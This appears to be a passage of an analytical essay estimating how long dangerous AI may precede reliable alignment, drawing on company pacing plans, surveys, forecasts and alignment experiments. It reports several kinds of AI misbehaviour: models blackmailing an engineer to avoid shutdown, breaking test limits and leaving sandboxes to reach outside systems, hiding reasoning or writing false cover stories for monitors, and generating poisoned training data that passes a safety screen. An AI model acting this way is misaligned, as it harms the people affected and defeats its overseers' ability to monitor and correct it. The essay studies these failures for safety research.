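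OpenAI reports a similar substitution. In August the company restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model, after finding early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, while use by other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%, though the restriction may have made Astra safer to work on.

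Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a takeoff would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four. That would be several times the effect of the six-week delay, because the waiting period restricts the use of AI for research. Each model would start helping later, so its successor would also arrive later, and the delays would accumulate.

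Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI). They got 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for the 60-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. He would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, but under the initial rule, most of the extra time would have to come from his four other proposals for legislation.

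These results also weaken Amodei's description of the six-week delay as very substantial. If Anthropic's research falls only three days behind, the delay uses up only three days of its research lead. Its next product may still come out six weeks late, which could cost a lot of revenue. But the company could repeat such a delay without losing much of its research lead.

The delay could still be worthwhile. Six weeks might be enough to fix a known weakness in computer security, which matters because a thief who copied the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. For alignment, the delay matters if Anthropic has specific problems in mind that it can fix by January, but the extra time can contribute little to research that takes years.

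### The dispute over a year or two

Lifland mainly objects to Amodei's belief that good choices can make the risk very small, apparently without much international coordination. He thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so he concludes that the two countries probably need a deal. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead anyway, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

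Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Yet by his own figures, a lead of 6 to 12 months would give America at most one extra year if it acted alone, and only if American companies used all of that time for safety. A second year would require more than that lead, and the last step of his September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments.

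America's lead over China could also change. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because American companies have made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs. If so, slower progress in America might slow China somewhat too, and the United States could spend more time on safety than its current lead suggests.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean, who write for the AI Futures Project, estimate that companies could delay takeoff by about a year if they limited capability research to 15% of their computing power from January 2027. A year is the lower end of the time Amodei asked for, but Larsen and Dean think it would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to arrange a longer slowdown.

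Neither side calculates how much alignment progress a year would bring. Amodei is optimistic because of the experiments that current models make possible, whereas Lifland doubts that such work will lead to high confidence about superintelligence. The best available test is whether alignment methods that work on one generation of models keep working on the next. Pachocki's account of chain-of-thought monitoring supports Lifland's view, although it concerns only one method.

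### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Researchers haven't found technical ways to control those models. Some insiders think researchers will find them, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

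Her sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This is more alarming than Pachocki's description of a method that is gradually becoming less reliable. But both accounts suggest that reliability is declining, and Pachocki published his under his own name.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that "the hardest safety work is still ahead", and that it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Neither company said it had solved the problem or gave a date by which it would.

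Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. The report is good evidence of serious disagreement among people who have seen the unreleased models, but much weaker evidence about the length of the gap, since "fixable" could mean in three months or in ten years.

### How much weight the companies' statements deserve

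Executives know more than outsiders about what their next models can do, so their capability forecasts are worth taking seriously, especially for the coming year. OpenAI did produce its AI research intern on time, though it set the target, built the system and judged the result itself. Inside knowledge is less useful for forecasting alignment, because no company has yet aligned a superintelligence or knows which problems will arise along the way.

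Commercial interests could distort the implied gap in either direction. A company looks more valuable to investors if it expects powerful AI soon, so it may forecast capabilities too early, which makes the gap look longer. It also has reason to sound confident about safety, which makes the gap look shorter. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks when Amodei published his November essay. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. That rise suggests investors didn't regard the delay as a serious loss.

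A company's warning can also serve its interests. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. Rules that slow everybody equally would help whoever is ahead. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, dismissed an earlier Anthropic appeal for coordination, saying he thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. Moving researchers to safety work and postponing a training run are better evidence of sincerity than essays, but neither shows that a year or two is the right estimate of the time needed.

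Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei has to believe this to justify Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to show others how to do so responsibly. He may be right, but his stake in the claim is a reason to give more weight to statements that are awkward for the company making them, such as OpenAI's admission that it doesn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

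OpenAI's figures are useful for a similar reason, since they record actual delays and computing requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold pending more evidence of alignment. Its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The 20% figure is a rare measurement of part of the safety tax. It suggests that better monitoring is feasible, but doesn't show how long researchers need to make that monitoring reliable for a much more capable AI.

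The companies also leave success largely undefined. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies and auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to continue. If he is right, a company could announce in 2028 that it had met its alignment standard on schedule while independent researchers thought the problem was years from a solution. OpenAI's abandoned team, by contrast, had to convince those researchers that it had succeeded. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. This may let them check whether the company meets its own standard, but they would still have to decide whether that standard was high enough.

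## Surveys of researchers and forecasting questions

Surveys reach many researchers who have no company strategy to defend, but no published survey appears to include a question about how long after dangerous AI arrives researchers will solve alignment. Surveyors often ask when AI will match people, and sometimes ask whether alignment is hard or whether the field is on track. They almost never ask when researchers will solve alignment, so readers can seldom calculate the gap by subtracting one date from the other.

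### What researchers think of the alignment problem

The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was conducted in autumn 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. One set of questions began with computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will carry out a request to the letter, even if the result isn't what people wanted. Of those who answered, 54% thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

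"Harder" could mean that alignment takes two years longer than other problems, or fifty. The respondents may also have seen little urgency because they expected advanced AI to be decades away. If so, they could think alignment very hard and still expect no gap.

In the same survey, only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. The median respondent gave about an even chance that, in 2043, at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The survey's combined forecast also gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 2043 date is four years earlier, which gives a gap of minus four years.

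That figure deserves very little weight, although the survey contains no better pair of dates. An AI could explain itself accurately and still pursue a harmful goal, and AI could become dangerous long before it can do every task.

Alignment researchers are more pessimistic about the order of events. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a spring 2024 survey of about 125 of them by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. The most common response to the statement that current research is on track to solve alignment before AGI was "somewhat disagree". According to AE Studio, fewer than one in ten believe today's methods will succeed in time. Respondents generally didn't expect AGI within five years, so most seem to have expected the gap between AGI and reliable alignment to start after early 2029.

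The respondents didn't indicate how long the gap would be. Someone who thinks alignment will come a month too late would disagree with the statement, and so would someone who thinks it will never come. A respondent could disagree and still expect no gap, if new methods replace the current ones in time. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also reports that respondents thought existing research programmes left many plausible approaches uncovered. AE Studio specialises in neglected approaches, so it benefits from this finding, but other surveys haven't contradicted the result.

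### Newer surveys and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with "superforecasters", who have strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May answers to questions about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The institute's highlights give no date for alignment.

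A few weeks later the panel estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert put the risk at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). With slow progress, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

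The estimates for rapid progress, taken as one person's views, imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. If that person expected robust alignment and robust defences by 2040, most of the later risk should disappear. The remaining risk suggests either that the gap between dangerous AI and reliable alignment or defence lasts well past 2050, or that some developers ignore good safety methods after they exist. The panellists' written reasons don't settle which. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

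People who work full-time on these risks expect AGI much sooner. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 people who attended a conference on existential risk in 2026. Their median date for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of jobs was 2033, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The organisers didn't ask when alignment would be solved. They say the main disagreements at the event included how well alignment is going and whether automated alignment research is a real strategy or only a hope.

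In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. Researchers may also want a slowdown because of unemployment or misuse, without having changed their minds about how long alignment takes.

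### Forecasting questions on the control problem

The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question titled *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" AGI*. Its community forecast was 1% in December 2024, with a range of 1% to 4%, from 211 forecasters, down from 10% in April 2022. According to *AI safety and timelines*, an essay for a contest on the platform, the control problem includes alignment and other approaches, such as restricting what an AI can do. The question resolves as "no" if researchers solve the problem after AGI but before superintelligence.

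A 99% chance of "no" is not a forecast of a long gap, because weak AGI might not be able to cause a catastrophe. In these questions, weak AGI means a single system that passes four tests, the hardest of which may be to pass for a person in a text-only conversation. If researchers solved the control problem a year after weak AGI and dangerous AI arrived a year after that, the question would resolve as "no" even though the gap would be minus one year.

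Another question, on Metaculus, is how much time will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. The median forecast was about six months in April 2022. In 2026 the median of 357 forecasters was 28 months, with a range of 8 to 117 months. Over the same period, the median date for weak AGI moved about ten years earlier, from 2037 to September 2027.

| Source | Who answered | When AI reaches the stated level | What they said about alignment or control |
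|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | Every task by 2047 (50% chance) | 57% think alignment is harder than other AI problems |
| Berg and colleagues, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | AGI generally not expected within five years | Fewer than one in ten think today's methods will be enough before AGI |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 conference attendees | Over 90% of jobs by 2033 | No date |
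| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | No date |
| Metaculus, 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | Weak AGI by September 2027 | 1% chance that control is solved first (211 forecasters, December 2024) |

Not every question went to every respondent, so some of these figures come from smaller groups than the table shows.

### Why subtracting one median from another misleads

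Combining Metaculus's medians can produce inconsistent dates. Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before November 2030, the median date for the platform's more demanding question about general AI. Probably nobody believes that superintelligence will come first. Different people answered the three questions, and the definitions differ. Even if one person had answered all three, the medians could not simply be added.

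The earlier example involved three respondents who disagreed, but the same thing can happen to one uncertain forecaster, who might think that three futures are equally likely:

| Future | Dangerous capability | Robust alignment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2035 | 7 years |
| B | 2030 | 2029 | −1 year |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2035 | 1 year |

The median dates are five years apart, but the median gap is one year. The five-year figure is the difference between the capability date in future B and the alignment date in future A, and none of the three futures has a five-year gap.

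The median gap depends on how the dates are paired, which can't be worked out from separate medians. Pairing the same six dates differently can give a median gap anywhere from minus one year to seven years, while the median dates stay five years apart.

The difference between the mean dates equals the mean gap, which is 2⅓ years here. But a forecaster who sees even a small chance that alignment is impossible can't give a mean date, because a mean requires a date in every future. In the mean gap, the year gained in future B also offsets a year of danger elsewhere. The world is exposed for seven, zero and one years in the three futures, an average of 2⅔ years.

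Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk of extinction or disempowerment, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). If they saw more risk partly because they expected less time for alignment, early dates for dangerous capabilities go with long gaps before reliable alignment. Comparing the separate medians for the two dates would then miss the most dangerous futures.

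### Who answers, and what the wording does

About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the October 2025 journal version of their paper that most groups responded at similar rates. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but researchers who worry about AI could still have been more willing to respond than others of the same age, country and seniority.

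Selection bias is a bigger problem in the survey of safety leaders. One commenter guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking in the field. Another pointed out that people who expect AGI late have less reason to become safety leaders, so the group's median date is probably earlier than AI researchers as a whole would give. AE Studio's sample has the same weakness, because people who think alignment will be easy are less likely to make a career of it.

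General AI researchers have the opposite limitation, because many have not studied the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and avoiding being shut down. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because learning about safety makes people worried, or because worried people read more about it. Either way, if asked when alignment will be reliable, many of these experts would mostly be giving a first impression.

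Small changes in wording can move the answers by more than most estimates of the gap. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents when human-level AI would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. If a survey used the first format for dangerous AI and the second for alignment, the format alone could create a gap of 17 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. The forecast for machines that could do every occupation was 2116, almost 70 years later than for machines that could do every task.

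Answers also depend on whether the question mentions a danger. Between 38% and 51% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the questions framed that risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that "our survey suggests not". Both results can be right, since a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked about it, but name misinformation first in an open question because it is already happening.

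Scenarios can also influence respondents' answers. In a discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which criticises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a commenter argued that the baseline scenario was too aggressive. It may have assumed faster progress than the panellists would have forecast if asked in another way.

Other questions are hard to interpret. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that respondents were very confident AI would operate outside human control within ten years. This could mean that AI escapes, or only that it does routine work without supervision.

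### Nobody has a track record on alignment

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked fairly quickly. In spring 2026, the institute's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the experts' forecast was probably too low.

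Nobody has solved alignment, so no forecast of when it will be solved has been proved right or wrong. A forecaster's good record on capabilities may not carry over to alignment. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, even in their own subject.

On Metaculus, 168 forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Incentives also make this figure hard to interpret, because the scoring system can't reward forecasters for giving a higher probability: if humans went extinct, no one would be alive to receive the points. The low figure may still be sincere, since people can expect the control problem to remain unsolved at weak AGI without expecting everyone to die within five years.

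### A question that would measure the gap

The simplest improvement is to ask each person for the gap itself. For loss of control, a suitable question might read:

> Let D be the first date on which a leading developer could, within a year, build an AI that would have at least a 10% chance of killing a million people if it tried. Let A be the first date on which two-thirds of a named panel of independent researchers agree that existing methods would make an AI of that ability reliably do what its developers intend, even without supervision. If governments and companies do not deliberately slow AI development, how many years after D will A come, at your 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles? A negative number means that A comes first, and any of the three answers may be "never".

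D, like the start of the gap, depends on what a developer could build. Grace and colleagues also asked about feasibility, not adoption. Allowing "never" as an answer lets a respondent who sees a 20% chance that alignment is impossible still give the first two numbers. A version about misuse would replace A with the date when defences could keep deaths below a million even if anyone could download the AI.

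Defining the terms would make the survey slower to answer. In the comments on *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a set of quick polls that a panel of 15 alignment researchers had also taken, one reader said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant. He suggested making the questions precise enough to publish on Metaculus. The organiser replied that extra precision might put some people off, which is a real drawback when only 15% respond already. Still, a smaller sample that understood the question would be more useful than thousands of answers to a vague one.

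The panel in the question could be wrong about A, and finding out could take decades. Surveyors could therefore add questions that resolve within a year. For example, they could ask for the chance that by the end of 2027 an independent team with full access to a leading model will find at least nine out of ten harmful goals that another team has secretly trained into it. People who forecast several such results well would be somewhat more credible on the longer-term question, though planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident.

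## Measurements of how fast alignment is improving

Forecasters predict AI ability by extending trends. If they had a similar trend for alignment, they could compare the two and estimate the gap from data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures for ability. The time horizon of leading models, here the length of task they complete half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for alignment.

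Alignment researchers mostly measure how often a model misbehaves in a particular test, and these rates are harder to extrapolate. Unlike an hour, which means the same for every model, a 10% misbehaviour rate depends on how strongly the test encourages misbehaviour. The rate also can't fall below zero. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test, its true misbehaviour rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could still misbehave up to 3,000 times if it met the same situation a million times. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and the result would apply only to situations like the test.

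Measurements of ability have large errors too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers about three and a half doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. As of January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Ability has risen so much that it is clearly improving despite these errors, but whether alignment appears to be improving can depend on the test.

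### Experiments on training Claude to behave well

Some of the strongest evidence of progress comes from tests for blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, they could prevent their own shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

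Anthropic released those two models only about five months apart. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that the company trained on dilemmas resembling the test, so the fall from 96% to zero partly measures how quickly developers can train a model for a test they already know.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account of this research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that also improves behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. Many of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data couldn't have described that test. The researchers averaged the model's misbehaviour across three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

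Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on these conversations also did best on a broader automated audit. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

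This is encouraging because the advice, documents and stories looked very different from the tests. The benefit also survived later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides separate support. It found that what a model reads about AI during pretraining affects its alignment, and that later training weakens this effect but does not remove it.

The experiments compare training methods, though, so they don't give a yearly rate of improvement. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. They also write that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would choose to take catastrophic action.

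### Misbehaviour across eight models

A better series comes from Anthropic's September 2026 investigation of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The models were taking security tests that a set-up mistake had left connected to the internet. Anthropic then ran eight models through similar simulated situations. In one, models could complete the task only by breaking the stated limits. In another, models had ordinary technical work that they couldn't finish without probing or leaving their closed test environment.

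| Model, roughly from oldest to newest | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In one of the two tests, Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5 did far worse than either. The results of the other test, in the last column, might by themselves suggest that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem. Anthropic doubts that the tests rank the models precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated auditor.

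The company also measured biased reasoning, in which a model reasons toward a convenient conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, average scores fell from 4.5–5.9 for most older models to about 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 again interrupted the trend, scoring about 4, which was worse than the 2.4 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

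The episode suggests two reasons why alignment may not improve as steadily as ability. The company's measurements were too imprecise to reveal the problem with its choice, and the less aligned version was the better product. A company would be much less likely to release a flagship model that was noticeably less able than the last one, because customers would complain.

### Why good test results may not carry over

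Anthropic's pre-release audits had not predicted the incidents. The company had never tested a security exercise that showed signs of being both real and simulated and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained models on dilemmas like the ones in their tests. Scores on those tests improved, but separate audits showed no reduction in misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmails, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have it. Once developers train for a test, its score is a much weaker guide to how the model will behave elsewhere.

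Researchers also keep discovering new failures, so the list of known failures could grow even if each one becomes rarer every year. A year after the blackmail result, Anthropic described four more, from simulations with models from six developers. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, Claude estimated a lower chance that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A blackmail test would not have revealed that bias.

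In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, were more hopeful seven months earlier, but their experiments contain hints of the same problem. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently depending on whether researchers asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe.

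Developers can't be sure of a model's alignment by inspecting its training data either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. This was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often such data arise by accident. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the amount of bad data is also a poor predictor of misalignment. Training on one selection of 5% of a harmful dataset produced misaligned behaviour up to 60% of the time, while a different 5% produced it only 20% of the time.

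In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. If the hardest problems appear only in more capable models, researchers are currently measuring progress on the easier ones, and fast progress on those is weak evidence that the harder ones will be solved quickly.

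### Tests that models recognise

In Anthropic's simulations of rule-breaking, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had first stated, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The measured rates may therefore be too high, which is the opposite of the common worry that models will behave better when they recognise a test. But during the real incident Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't, so researchers can't simply discard the runs in which a model calls its surroundings fake.

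How often a model takes severely harmful actions depends at least as much on the circumstances as on the model. Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts and found nothing as severe as the four incidents, which consisted of seven runs, or about one in 69 million. In simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Much of the difference is probably because ordinary runs seldom combine the same temptation with internet access. A change in circumstances could therefore raise or lower either rate, even if the models were no better aligned.

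Pachocki's warning about chain-of-thought monitoring applies to Anthropic's models too. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If developers see less of their models' reasoning, they could detect less misbehaviour even if the models misbehave just as often.

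Lindsey's team has responded by shifting from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to research that could help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes should produce useful monitoring tools sooner. But if robust alignment requires a fuller understanding of neural networks, they could delay it even as results on current problems improve.

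### Whether AI speeds up safety research as much

AI agents have already done some alignment research, as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* showed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe the process in a blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten known failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one on a small model for about half an hour and sharing their results. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

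Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The 6.4 hours therefore can't be used to calculate how much agents would speed up alignment research.

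In a smaller trial that was closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding ways to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten known failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

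Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents learned within about half an hour whether a method worked, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so each attempt to fix such a failure would take much longer.

OpenAI's figures cover research more broadly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 25% for writing code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. The overall figure doesn't separate safety research from capability research, but the variation suggests that AI will help most in fields with many tasks of the kinds agents complete more often.

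Recent tests give some support to Bowkis and colleagues' argument that AI will speed up safety research less because more of it depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment researchers constantly need new evaluations, and their conceptual work is largely judging arguments. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but cautioned that progress in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

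People also have to check research done by AI for sabotage, which takes longer when the research concerns safety. UK AISI has tested Claude models as simulated research assistants because a misaligned assistant could sabotage future systems, for instance by adding subtle bugs to the tools that monitor them. For all these reasons, AI will probably speed up safety research less than other research, but nobody has measured how much less.

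### What unequal speed-ups do to the gap

Suppose dangerous AI becomes possible when alignment still needs five years of work by human researchers without AI's help. If AI makes safety research *s* times as fast and capability research *c* times as fast, the gap lasts 5 ÷ *s* years. In that time, capabilities advance as much as they would have in 5 × *c* ÷ *s* years without that help.

| | No AI help | Both 10 times as fast | Capability 10 times, safety 3 times as fast |
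|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gap | 5 years | 6 months | 20 months |
| Capability progress during the gap, at the old pace | 5 years' worth | 5 years' worth | Nearly 17 years' worth |
| Gap if more capable AI needs extra safety work | 6¼ years | 7½ months | 5 years |
| Capability progress in that case | 6¼ years' worth | 6¼ years' worth | 50 years' worth |

If AI speeds up both capabilities and safety research tenfold, the gap shrinks by nine-tenths, but capabilities advance just as far before it closes. If AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold and safety research only threefold, the gap shrinks by two-thirds, but capabilities advance more than three times as far as they would without AI. A gap that lasts fewer months can therefore be more dangerous.

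In the last two rows, the amount of safety work grows instead of staying fixed. Each year's worth of capability progress adds 0.2 years of safety work, because methods for today's models may not work on their successors. With unequal speed-ups, the gap is five years, and AI saves only 15 months. If each year's worth of progress added 0.3 years or more, safety research would never catch up.

These numbers are invented, and real speed-ups would change over time, but the example shows why an equal speed-up matters so much to anyone who expects AI to solve alignment. Developers could also improve the ratio by using less AI labour on capability research. If they stopped that research completely and safety work still ran three times as fast, the gap would last 20 months and the models would get no more capable.

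### What a usable measure would need

A measure of alignment progress needs a unit that keeps its meaning as models improve. One option is to adapt METR's time horizon and measure the longest task that a model can do unsupervised while breaking a clear rule in fewer than one run in 10,000. If this length doubled every six months, it would grow 8-fold in 18 months, while the length of task that models can complete would grow 32-fold at the current pace. The amount of work that models could do but people couldn't safely give them would grow quickly, and forecasters could measure the growth.

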